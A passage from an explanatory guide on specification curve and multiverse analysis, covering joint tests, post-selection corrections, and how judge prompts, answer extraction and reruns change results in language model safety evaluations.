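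The draft applies the test to the hurricanes and to a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. They answered real job advertisements with invented résumés under either distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, or names such as Emily and Greg. They reported that employers called back fewer applicants with Black names, and that these applicants gained less from a better résumé. The 90 specifications for each finding combine two kinds of regression, three samples (men, women or both) and fifteen ways to measure the quality of a résumé.

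| Finding | Median effect | Estimates with the predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 pp fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 pp less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

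Simonsohn and colleagues conclude that the callback finding is robust, the résumé finding is weak, and the hurricane finding is not robust at all. In 425 of the 500 data sets with shuffled hurricane names, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the 37 significant ones in the real data are no evidence of an effect.

The résumé finding shows why the comparison with shuffled data is needed. If there were no effect, 13 or more of 90 independent tests would be significant less than once in a thousand times. These specifications overlap, and 13 or more of them were significant in roughly 16% of the shuffled data sets. Bertrand and Mullainathan's own evidence was also indirect. They reported that a better résumé significantly helped applicants without Black names and did not significantly help those with Black names, but they didn't report a test of the difference. That difference is not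 significant in either of their specifications.

The middle column shows that agreement in sign can be weak evidence. These p-values count ties as half, and no curve can exceed 90 out of 90, so a p-value of 0.125 means that all 90 estimates also had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets.

The joint test also protects against some faulty specifications. In a simulation, Simonsohn and colleagues generated counts that broke the assumptions of Poisson regression, a common model for counts. They ran five regressions, each using a different proxy for a variable that had no real effect. Each regression alone gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test did so about 5% of the time, the intended rate, because the resampled data had the same fault.

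### Running the test in practice

Some studies have no labels to shuffle. For instance, an evaluator might ask whether longer responses tend to be less safe, when the lengths were not randomly assigned. Cosme's tutorial describes an alternative in which the analyst subtracts the estimated effect from the outcomes for each specification, so that no effect remains, then bootstraps the altered data and runs the whole curve on each sample.

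When HBS RCS reviewed the available software, no package could run the joint test. The R package specr has since added only the version for data without random assignment, so an evaluator with paired items still has to program the coin tosses.

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 500 shuffles, Simonsohn and colleagues could report nothing lower than "p < 0.002", because one shuffle in 500 is 0.2%. specr's guide, *Inference with specification curve analysis*, reports p < 0.001 in a demonstration with only ten resamples, which can't justify a claim much stronger than p < 0.1. The guide recommends at least 1,000 resamples for real use.

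For the 1,000-item evaluation, the average z-value is -0.46, which gives a joint p-value of 0.62. Showing that conditions A and B are equivalent would require a joint test that uses a margin.

### Which individual results are reliable?

A joint test summarizes the whole curve in one result, which can hide a real effect. In the 10,000-item version of the running example, the average z-value was not significant (p = 0.12), but four specifications showed a significant fall, with p-values of 0.00002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.02. The first three stay below 0.05 even after multiplying every p-value by eight, a crude correction for running eight tests.

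These results are consistent because the eight specifications measure two different things. Condition B almost certainly causes more unfinished responses. Even in the 1,000-item version, all twelve unfinished responses were under B, and if the condition made no difference, all twelve would fall on the same side only one time in 2,048. Four of the specifications include this effect and four leave it out, so the average dilutes it. The developers of specr long hesitated to add the joint test because they feared it would be misused on such mixed sets. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) had described this danger.

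Methods for post-selection inference let an analyst look at all the results, pick one, and still make a valid claim about it. One such method multiplies each p-value by the number of specifications, but with 1,728 specifications it would require an unadjusted p-value below 0.00003, and it is needlessly strict when the specifications are similar.

Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024) developed a less demanding correction in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*. The method repeatedly flips the signs of each observation's contributions to the results, using the same flips for every specification. In the running example, this amounts to the coin tosses described above. For each set of flips, the analyst records only the largest absolute z-value on the curve. A specification's corrected p-value is the share of flipped data sets in which this value is at least as large as the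 absolute value of the specification's real z-value.

If all the specifications are nearly the same, the largest z-value is hardly bigger than the others, so the correction is mild. If they differ a lot, the largest value will often be high by chance, so the correction is stricter. Girardi and colleagues prove that the method limits the rate of false positives. It can also estimate the minimum number of specifications that have a real effect, which is a valid alternative to counting significant results.

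The original version doesn't account for groups of related observations. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends it to statistical models that include such groups, like several wordings of the same request. Its guarantee also covers subsets that the analyst chooses after seeing the results, but it is approximate and requires many groups.

Other recent work starts from different assumptions:

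- *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) is for researchers who registered one analysis and then want to report another. Suppose an evaluator planned to weight items equally, and would have looked at topics only if the first result was not significant. A valid interval for the second analysis then considers only the possible data sets in which the first result isn't significant. This requires an honest account of what the evaluator would have done with different data.
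- *Global p-Values in Multi-Design Studies* (2025) combines the p-values of many analyses into one and doesn't use the effect sizes at all.
- *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) replaces p-values with e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 or more then occurs at most 5% of the time. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, however much the specifications overlap, so no shuffling is needed.

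For most safety evaluations, the correction based on the largest z-value seems the most useful of these. It identifies which specifications show a change, and it requires only the coin tosses already used in the joint test.

### Robustness checks, multiverse analysis and many analysts

Researchers checked alternative analyses long before specification curves existed. A typical economics paper has a table with a handful of columns, each reporting a slightly different regression. The authors choose the columns, so they can leave out the ones that weaken their case. A specification curve makes this harder because anyone can see whether a combination is missing from the grid.

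In the 1980s, the economist Edward Leamer proposed running every possible set of control variables and calling a result robust only if it was significant in all of them. Under this rule, one badly chosen specification is enough to disqualify a true finding. The callback result would fail, since 5 of the 90 specifications are not significant. Specification curves vary other choices as well as the control variables, such as how to measure the outcome and which observations to exclude.

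Multiverse analysis is the method most similar to a specification curve. Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, using the example of a study that had linked women's fertility to their religiosity and political views. They focused on the choices researchers make when turning raw answers into a data set, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile. After dropping inconsistent combinations of choices, they had 120 versions of the data for the study's first experiment and 210 for the second.

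The original paper reported a significant effect on religiosity in the first experiment (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 data sets gave a significant result. In the second experiment, 88 of 210 did, and the results depended heavily on how one ambiguous survey answer was classified. That answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe either a single woman or one in a relationship.

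Multiverse analysis and specification curve analysis differ mainly in how they present and test the results. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, a multiverse analysis usually shows a histogram and a grid of p-values, while a specification curve plots the estimates and adds a joint test. Steegen and colleagues say that their multiverse method doesn't give a single value for the strength of the evidence, though they mention averaging the p-values as a possible summary. A grid of p-values doesn't show how large the effects are, so a specification curve is better suited to an evaluator who cares about a margin.

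Steegen and colleagues also advise removing ambiguous choices from the next study. A clearer question about relationships would have reduced their 120 data sets to 40 and their 210 to 70. If a length limit cuts off responses in a safety evaluation, the evaluator can raise the limit and rerun the test, which would remove the most influential choice in the running example. Registering one of the two scoring rules in advance would stop the evaluator from picking the more convenient result, but readers still wouldn't know what result the other rule would have given.

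Many-analyst studies also produce a range of results from one data set, but they do it by having different people analyse the data, as the 164 finance teams mentioned earlier did. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) does the same with AI systems and plots their results as specification curves. One of its data sets comes from a randomised trial of how AI affects the time programming tasks take, and another is used to study whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. In one test, the AI analysts received a human team's documented analysis of the red card data and could depart from it where they saw good reason.

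Such a study can include analyses that no single researcher would have listed. But popular choices appear many times and unusual ones rarely or never, so the median partly reflects the analysts' habits. Two analysts also usually differ in several choices, so it is hard to tell which choice caused the difference between their results. In a full grid like the one with eight specifications, every specification can be compared with another that differs in only one choice.

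## Which choices in a language model evaluation change the result?

The running example had three analytic choices. A real evaluation has many more, some made before the model writes any responses. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty, from the version of the model to the rule for retrying failed requests. It helps to sort them by whether changing the choice requires new responses from the model.

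| Choice | Examples of options | New responses needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | Accept only one exact answer format, or search the text more flexibly | No |
| Judge | A keyword program, an LLM judge or a person; the judge's instructions | No |
| Unreadable or unfinished responses | Count as unsafe, leave out, or score by hand | No |
| Exclusions | Drop faulty items, duplicates or outliers | No |
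| Averaging | Equal weight per item, per topic or per benchmark | No |
| Statistical model | Treat items as independent, or group related ones | No |
| Prompt wording | Phrasing, system prompt, number of worked examples | Yes |
| Answer format | Multiple choice or free text | Yes |
| Temperature | Always the most probable word, or some degree of chance | Yes |
| Limits | Maximum length, number of attempts, time to reason | Yes |
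| Model version | A fixed release, or whatever the provider currently serves | Yes |

An LLM judge costs money to run, but it scores responses that already exist. In the running example, all eight specifications use the same 2,000 responses, and the judge adds 2,000 calls. If the evaluator also tries three prompt wordings, two answer formats and two temperatures, the model has to generate 24,000 responses across the twelve combinations, and the judge has to score each one. Applying the original eight analyses to each combination gives a curve with 96 specifications.

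New runs are still cheap compared with experiments on people. Vaccaro says that trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs cents per call, and argues that this makes it easy to try many and report only one. But a new run is sometimes impossible because the provider has changed or withdrawn the model.

Reanalysing stored responses describes the same behaviour in a different way, whereas a new run produces new behaviour. A multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise a safe answer, and a free-text question tests whether it writes one, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong. If users talk to a model at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 measures something slightly different from what they will see.

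### A change in the score or in the difference?

Studies of analytic choices usually report how much a choice changes a score, but an evaluator comparing two conditions needs to know how much it changes the difference between their scores. If a choice changes the score under condition A by a and the score under condition B by b, the difference (B minus A) changes by b − a. For example, a stricter judge that lowers both scores by 10 percentage points does not change the difference.

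In the running example, dropping the twelve items with unfinished responses reversed the sign of the difference between A and B, although neither score changed much. All twelve items had a safe response under A and an unfinished one under B, so dropping them lowered A's score from 90.0% to 89.9% (888 of 988 items) and raised B's from 89.2% to 90.3% (892 of 988). In general, a choice can change the result of a comparison when it depends on something that differs between the conditions, as the number of unfinished responses did here.

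A choice can also change the difference between two conditions even when it treats both alike. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe under A and 14% under B, and a keyword program misses half of the unsafe responses in each. The measured rates are then 5% and 7%, so the measured difference is 2 pp instead of 4 pp.

### The dollar sign that halved a score

Singh's experiment with answer extraction is the clearest case of a result changing greatly when the same stored responses are rescored. The standard software for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has two extraction filters. The stricter one looks for the final answer after four hash signs and doesn't accept a dollar sign before the number, which the model, a small version of Qwen2.5, often wrote. The strict filter rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, but another extraction program marked 336 of those as correct. These answers explain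 the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% mentioned earlier.

In a separate test on 200 problems, Singh compared the choice of filter with three choices that need new runs. The reference accuracy was 57.5%.

| Change from the reference setup | New responses? | Accuracy | Items that got worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict extraction filter | No | 12.0% | 91 / 0 |
| Worked examples shown as earlier turns of a conversation | Yes | 51.5% | 30 / 18 |
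| Problem given as plain text, without chat formatting | Yes | 47.5% | 42 / 22 |
| All of the software's default settings | Yes | 49.5% | 38 / 22 |

Compressing this model changed an average of 28.7% of the results on the same problems, and removing the chat formatting changed 32%. On 400 exam questions from MMLU, removing the formatting raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so the direction of the effect depended on the benchmark.

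The choice in the table that takes the least compute to vary had by far the largest effect, but it is also the easiest to check. All 91 changes it caused went in the same direction, and reading a few of the rejected answers shows that they are correct. The changes from new runs went in both directions, and reading the responses wouldn't show which setup is right.

These results only cover the score of one uncompressed model. Singh didn't test whether the filter would change the difference between a model and its compressed version, but it easily could. Suppose both solve 57% of the problems, and the original writes a dollar sign in 60% of its answers while the compressed version does so in 50%. If dollar signs are equally common in right and wrong answers, the strict filter gives the original 22.8% and the compressed version 28.5%. Compression would seem to have improved the model by almost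 6 pp, when it only changed how the model writes its answers.

### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

For safety benchmarks, the most detailed evidence concerns the instructions to an LLM judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), six models answered each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4-6 judged every response under twelve different prompts. This produced 28,812 judgments, and Zhang excluded the approximately 4.6% that were unreadable.

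All twelve prompts define harm in the same way, as specific information that someone could use to carry out the harmful request. They differ in three respects:

- Structure: the judge either examines the response claim by claim or gives one overall verdict.
- Framing: the prompt either tells the judge that it is an experienced safety evaluator or gives it no role.
- Wording: each of the four combinations has three versions, written independently.

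Depending on the judge's prompt, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). Changing only the prompt's wording could move the share by 20.1 points. The swing averaged 13.4 points across the six models but was only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1, which gave few harmful responses under any prompt. The choice of prompt would not change the result for a model that gave no borderline responses.

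Most of the disagreement was about copyright. The 100 requests for copyrighted text had a swing of 39.6 pp, while no other category exceeded 5.4 pp. Averaged over the six models, the harmful-response rate moved by about 12 pp between the most lenient and the strictest prompt. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it could account for about 10 pp of that. For a developer who mainly cares about weapons, the relevant category is chemical and biological harm, where the swing was 4.3 pp, still more than twice a 2 pp margin.

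The ranking of the models was fairly stable, and DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every prompt. But the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 was not robust. The published rates varied by 18.6 pp for GLM-5 and 17.1 pp for Sonnet. Because the two rates mostly moved together, the difference between them varied by only 9 pp, from 1.8 pp in GLM-5's favour to 7.2 pp in Sonnet's.

With a 2 pp margin, the type of prompt determines whether the observed difference falls within the margin. The two models are less than 2 pp apart under all six prompts that ask for an overall verdict. Under all six that ask for a claim-by-claim examination, GLM-5 has more harmful responses, by 2.1 to 7.2 pp. With only 400 requests, even a difference of zero would pass TOST only if the two models received different verdicts on fewer than 6% of them. The judge was also rating its own model's responses here, which might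 affect how prompt structure changes its verdicts.

Zhang had no human ratings to compare with, so we can't tell which prompt is most accurate. Zhang also ran each prompt only once, so some of the smaller swings may be chance, particularly since the gap between the highest and lowest of twelve numbers can't be negative and tends to grow with more prompts.

A second experiment used three judge models but gave each one different prompts. GLM-5 received all the third versions of the prompts and classified 14.2% of responses as harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet. Zhang acknowledges that this design mixes the effect of the judge with that of the prompt. The first experiment partly separates the two effects, because Sonnet used the same third versions there and classified 17.0% of responses as harmful, on a simple average of the published rates. GLM-5 was therefore probably the more lenient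 judge, and its rate was higher than 7.9% because its prompts were stricter.

### Dividing the variation among the choices

With a complete grid of specifications, an analyst can calculate how much of the variation in the results comes from each choice. The usual measure is eta squared (η²). These are DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rates under the twelve prompts, in per cent:

| Structure and framing | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
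|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no role | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Overall verdict, expert role | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Overall verdict, no role | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |
| **Average** | **24.30** | **18.60** | **35.83** |

The average of all twelve rates is 26.24. Subtracting it from each rate, squaring the results and adding them up gives the total variation, which is 849. To find the part due to wording, replace each rate with the average of its column and do the same. Each column has four rates, so this gives

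4 × [(24.30 − 26.24)² + (18.60 − 26.24)² + (35.83 − 26.24)²] ≈ 616.

η² for wording = 616 / 849 ≈ 0.73.

Wording therefore accounts for 73% of the variation, structure for 18% and framing for 1%. The remaining 8% comes from combinations, where the effect of one choice depends on another. These figures treat the third versions as if they shared one wording, though each of the twelve prompts has its own text. Counting all the variation within a row as wording would raise its share to 79%.

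It would be natural to conclude that wording matters far more than structure. But the third versions were much stricter than the others, and if Zhang had written only two versions of each prompt, the result would have been different:

| Source of variation | DeepSeek V3's rate, all 12 prompts | DeepSeek V3's rate, without version 3 | GLM-5's rate minus Sonnet's, all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
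| Wording | 73% | 23% | 10% |
| Structure | 18% | 59% | 65% |
| Framing | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Combinations | 8% | 14% | 11% |

Without the third versions, structure has the largest share, although the judge and the responses have not changed. Eta squared depends as much on the options listed for a choice as on the choice itself. Temperature will have a small share if the options are 0 and 0.1, and probably a larger one if they are 0 and 1.5. Someone could therefore make a choice look harmless by listing only options that are nearly the same.

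The last column is the relevant one for comparing the two models. Wording accounts for 79% of the variation in GLM-5's rate and 64% of the variation in Sonnet's, but only 10% of the variation in the difference between them, because the strict versions raised both rates by similar amounts. Structure accounts for the largest share of the variation in the difference, because asking for an overall verdict raised Sonnet's rate by 5.9 pp on average and GLM-5's by only 2.2 pp. An evaluator who looked only at the variation in each model's rate would therefore concentrate on wording, even though structure affects the comparison more.

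Eta squared also has no units. The total variation is 849 in the first column and only 63 in the last, so 65% of the variation in the last column is a smaller amount than 18% of the variation in the first. It's clearer to also report the effect in percentage points (pp). On average, GLM-5's rate is 3.75 pp higher than Sonnet's when the judge works claim by claim, and 0.05 pp higher when it gives an overall verdict. A share near zero doesn't prove that a choice is unimportant. If a choice raises the result by 5 pp in half of the specifications and lowers it by 5 pp in the other half, its own share is zero and all of its effect appears under combinations.

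### Rerunning the same judge

An evaluator should measure how much results vary when nothing is changed before attributing a difference to a particular choice. Yorke (2026) did this in *Behind Aggregate Scores* for Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares two models' answers to difficult coding and mathematics prompts. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers, not their safety.

Yorke used the same 500 prompts and the same answers from two models throughout. GPT-4.1 judged every pair of answers in both orders, giving a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are tied. Yorke varied the judge's instructions in three ways: they used Arena-Hard's own criteria or put accuracy first, let the judge reason before its verdict or asked only for the verdict, and either did or didn't describe the task as coding assistance. In October 2026, Yorke ran each of the eight setups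 twice, and the default setup three times, on a fixed version of the judge at temperature 0.

A commercially hosted model isn't fully repeatable, even at a temperature of 0. Rerunning the default setup changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of the prompts, but the score moved by about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

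To isolate the effect of an instruction, Yorke therefore subtracts the average rerun rate of the two setups from the share of outcomes that differ between them. For the verdict-only setup, whose own rerun rate was 5.6%, this gives

41.6% − (21.2% + 5.6%) / 2 = 28.2 pp.

| Change from the default setup | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Average rerun rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 pp |
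| Accuracy first | -0.49 | 26.9% | 20.3% | 6.7 pp |
| Verdict only | -4.09 | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 pp |

Most of the 26.9% in the second row would have occurred without new instructions, so an evaluator who didn't rerun the default setup would greatly overestimate how much the criteria matter.

The score compares two models directly, so a change in the score is a change in the measured difference between them. GPT-4.1 mini came out slightly ahead of o3-mini in all four setups in which the judge reasons first, with average scores from 53.0 to 53.9, and level or just behind in all four verdict-only setups, with averages from 49.4 to 49.9. The scores differed mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes in the verdict-only setups. The verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, such as having the judge write its own answer first, so the study doesn't show that reasoning alone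 made the difference. The verdict-only setup was more repeatable, but a judge that calls nearly half the pairs a tie isn't necessarily more accurate.

In an earlier experiment, replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcomes on 38.3% of the prompts. The two judges support the same conclusion about which model is better overall, but a developer using them to select individual responses for review would get quite different lists from each.

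Verdict changes that cancel out in the score still raise the discordance rate, which makes equivalence harder to show. If a safety judge changed 21.2% of its verdicts on a second run, an evaluator would need about 4,540 items to show that two runs of the same condition are equivalent, with a margin of 2 percentage points and 80% power. Safe-or-unsafe verdicts may well be more stable than comparisons of two good answers, but an evaluator can only find out by rerunning the judge.

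### Models as simulated survey respondents

The largest grids of specifications come from social science, where researchers have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents or experimental subjects. These studies measure simulated opinions and behaviour, not safety, so their numbers can't be used to predict how far a safety score would move. They are useful here because testing most of their choices requires new model runs, and because their results are mostly differences or correlations, which would not change if the overall level of the answers shifted.

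In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) used 252 language model configurations to simulate 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on their feelings towards Black and white Americans. The configurations combined nine models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic information, and three ways of presenting the questions. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people. In the simulations, it ranged from -0.40 to 0.78 across the 232 configurations with usable results.

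Samples of 85 would produce some of this spread by chance. If researchers drew 232 such samples of real people from a population with a correlation of 0.26, the results would typically range from about -0.05 to 0.5. The simulated range is about twice as wide. Cummins found the same range among the configurations with a temperature of 0, so randomness in the models' answers isn't the main cause.

Individual jumps between configurations are weaker evidence. With one model and all other settings fixed, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and -0.18 at 1.5. The differences among the first three values could be chance, although Cummins describes these results as dramatic effects of minor changes. The three values fall and rise with no pattern, and a correlation from 85 people has a standard error of about 0.11. Repeating each configuration, as Yorke did, would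 have shown whether the differences were chance.

Choosing the best configuration and reusing it doesn't seem to work either, because configurations that were better at ranking people on belief in a just world were somewhat worse at reproducing the correlation. In a second study, Cummins tried 66 configurations on Argyle and colleagues' finding that simulated respondents reproduced the pattern of associations in real survey data. Across them, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

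Vaccaro ran a similar demonstration with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The 2,430 specifications combine nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of mentioning the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. Only the outlier rule could be varied by reanalysing stored responses, so the other choices required 1,215 separate sets of runs. Vaccaro measured anchoring with an index on which 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Across the specifications, the index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.

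The index measures how much the number affects the estimates, so the variation here is in the effect itself, not just in the level of the answers. A researcher could pick three models that show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. However, the nine models are different subjects and the five questions are different tasks. If some models anchor and others don't, a wide range is the correct result, and the evaluator should report it by model. Vaccaro offers the curve as an illustration and doesn't divide the variation among the choices, so it isn't clear how much of the range comes from arbitrary choices, such as how to mention the number.

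Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, had six models answer three questions from a 2024 American election survey, using a grid of 2,592 cells that varied the model, the simulated person, the framing of the question, the tone of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of examples. The gap between simulated supporters of the two parties kept its direction in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and 83% on the third. Its size was less trustworthy, at 1.7 to 2.2 times the real gap on well-posed questions.

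On gun control, the framing of the question explained the most variation (16%), followed by the choice of model (6.5%). On the other two questions, the choice of model explained the most. Even on gun control, the separate effects of the six choices add up to at most about half of the variation, since none of the other four explained more than the model did. The rest must come from combinations of choices or from chance, so testing one choice at a time, with the others fixed, would have missed much of what changed the answers.

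## Who decides which analyses are defensible?

Whoever draws up the list of specifications decides, and can change the result without changing the data. Suppose the evaluator in the running example lists five nearly identical ways of leaving out unfinished responses, such as dropping every response that reaches the length limit and every response that stops in mid-sentence. If all five give the same estimates, the list grows from 8 specifications to 24 and contains no new information. The evaluator could just as easily list five ways of counting these responses as unsafe. With 10,000 items, the three lists give these results:

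| List | Median difference | Significant falls | p-value of the joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8 specifications | -0.6 pp | 4 of 8 | 0.12 |
| 24, with five ways of leaving responses out | +0.1 pp | 4 of 24 | about 0.7 |
| 24, with five ways of counting them as unsafe | -1.0 pp | 20 of 24 | below 0.01 |

The joint test keeps its 5% false positive rate for any list that the evaluator fixes in advance, but it does not guarantee that rate if someone chooses among the three rows after seeing the results.

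The rule against near-copies would exclude both longer lists. But it doesn't exclude options that differ in substance and are worse, which are the main concern of Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. If an analyst makes five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only 1 of the 32 combinations uses the better option throughout. With three options each, it is 1 in 243. The median of such a curve mostly reflects the worse options, while the large number of specifications makes the analysis look thorough.

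### A real effect that disappears

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrate the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations. They first imitated an analyst who includes every option, combining 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, all 16 combinations of four control variables, and four rules for outliers. The median of the resulting 1,216 estimates was 0.01. Only 27% were significant, and some of those were in the wrong direction.

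They then kept only the options they could justify. They combined several blood markers, because a single marker is a noisy measure, and always removed extreme values. They left open whether to control for fatigue. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for it distorts the estimate. If inflammation causes depression partly by making people tired, controlling for fatigue removes part of the effect. They couldn't tell from the data which account was right, so they ran two sets of six specifications, one with the control and one without. Without it, which was the correct choice for these data, the estimates ran from 0.14 to 0.16 and all were significant. With it, the estimates ran from -0.04 to 0.01 and none were significant.

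Most researchers would have noticed from the full plot of 1,216 estimates that fatigue largely determined the direction of the effect, but someone who read only the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

Poor specifications can also make a weak result look stable. For *When AI Analysts Disagree*, AI agents reanalysed ten published papers. One of these papers claimed that an action had a later effect, and 91 of 192 specifications (47%) supported the claim with a significant estimate. But 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the action took place. A reader who saw only the 47% figure would have had no reason to suspect this.

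### Which options are interchangeable?

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort analytic choices into three types:

- **Interchangeable options (Type E).** There is good reason to expect the options to work about equally well, so they belong on the same curve.
- **Options of unequal merit (Type N).** One option is better for the question at hand, and the analyst should use it. If the others are of interest, they belong in a separate analysis.
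- **Uncertain cases (Type U).** The options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better. The analyst should run them separately and treat the results as exploratory.

Options may not be interchangeable because they measure the same thing with different accuracy, estimate different effects, or include one that is much less precise. Changing the benchmark, for example, changes the effect being estimated. Suppose an evaluator averages four safety benchmarks, on which the score changes by -0.2, -0.3, +0.1 and -2.8 pp. The average change is -0.8 pp, or -0.1 pp without the last benchmark. Both averages are correct, but they estimate different effects, and plotting them on a single curve would make the result look fragile. Nearly all of the decline is on one benchmark, so the evaluator should report the benchmarks separately.

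A keyword program and an LLM judge may differ in accuracy. If a scorer makes errors at the same rates under both conditions, then

measured difference = true difference × (share of unsafe responses it catches − share of safe responses it wrongly flags).

The keyword program in the earlier example caught half of the unsafe responses, so a true fall of 4 pp appeared as 2 pp. A judge that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones would show a fall of 3.7 pp. Putting both on the curve would add specifications that understate the fall, which would help anyone who wants to show equivalence. It wouldn't test whether the fall is robust.

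Published specification curves have included many poor measures. One study of adolescents' well-being and technology use measured well-being with whole questionnaires and with every possible combination of questionnaire items. More than 15,000 of its measures were shortened questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.14, so about 86% of the variation in the answers is noise. The whole questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.80.

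Two LLM judges are probably interchangeable if they agree with human ratings about equally often. The evaluator should check this agreement under each condition, because a judge that is too lenient only towards condition B would change the difference between the two conditions' scores. The evaluator can do this after collecting the data, as long as they compare the judges with the human ratings and don't look at which judge gives the more welcome result.

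Without human ratings, it is uncertain whether one choice of judge is more defensible than another. Zhang's twelve judge prompts are an example. The two types of prompt give different results for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet, and averaging over all twelve would hide the difference.

The eight specifications in the running example also measure two different effects, so they should form two curves of four. The estimates run from -1.75 to -0.80 pp when unfinished responses count as unsafe, and from -0.45 to +0.40 pp when the evaluator leaves them out.

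### What a curve can do about disagreement

Critics and defenders of a result may accept different specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledged in their first draft that a specification curve "will not end debates" about which ones to run, but they argue that it helps people see what they disagree about. If two researchers accept nearly the same specifications and still report different results, each has picked a convenient few from a shared list. If their lists barely overlap, they disagree about which analyses are valid, and each can publish a separate curve.

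Suppose a developer thinks it is wrong to count unfinished responses as unsafe, and a critic thinks it is wrong to leave them out. The critic's curve is the first of the two above, and the developer's is the second. Because the curves don't overlap, the choice of scorer or weighting can't explain the dispute, so the only remaining disagreement is over how to treat unfinished responses.

This reply works if people read the curve this way. Del Giudice and Gangestad complain that researchers often haven't. When parts of a curve disagree, researchers tend to conclude that the result isn't robust instead of asking which part answers their question. The line between a robustness check and a new question isn't always clear in the method's own paper either. Its hurricane example varied the control variables, but a 2018 version of the paper advised that such choices usually don't belong in robustness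 tests.

Sorting the options also gives the analyst more discretion. A developer who dislikes one judge's results can look for a reason to call that judge inferior. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that analysts must justify each classification with evidence or theory, so readers can examine the reasons. That is better than an unexplained list, but a motivated analyst can often find a plausible reason, especially after seeing the results.

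### Registering the list in advance

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data. A plan normally names a single analysis. If another valid analysis would have led to a different conclusion, the researchers have unknowingly committed themselves to one of the two conclusions. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore suggest registering the whole specification curve.

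Vaccaro, whose anchoring experiment showed how widely results can vary, has proposed a template for experiments with AI agents. It asks researchers to state in advance:

- the exact version of each model, its settings, the limits on length and time, and for models accessed online, the date of access;
- every prompt word for word, including the prompt and version of any LLM judge;
- what they will do with refused or malformed responses, and when they will retry a request;
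- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory;
- every model, prompt and setting they will use to test robustness, with a promise to report all the results;
- how they will combine those results, for example with a specification curve or by reporting the worst case;
- how many prompts and models they already tried in pilot tests, and whether the results influenced the plan.

They also confirm that they haven't started collecting data and say whether they will share the raw responses. A plan can have stages if the rules for moving between them are fixed. For instance, researchers could commit to using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%.

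Horton and colleagues have questioned the value of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration is necessary precisely because it is so easy to try many versions. Publishing the code isn't enough, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show which versions came before it.

The template can't stop someone from running the whole evaluation privately, registering the version that worked, and omitting the pilot tests. An evaluator can make this less useful by registering the list of analyses and then running them on new test items.

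Registering a list of analyses also doesn't make it a good list. An evaluator who knows that condition B produces longer responses can guess that more of them will be cut off, and can register the list of 24, which includes five ways of excluding the cut-off responses. Readers still need to know why each option is included.

### Letting AI agents choose the analyses

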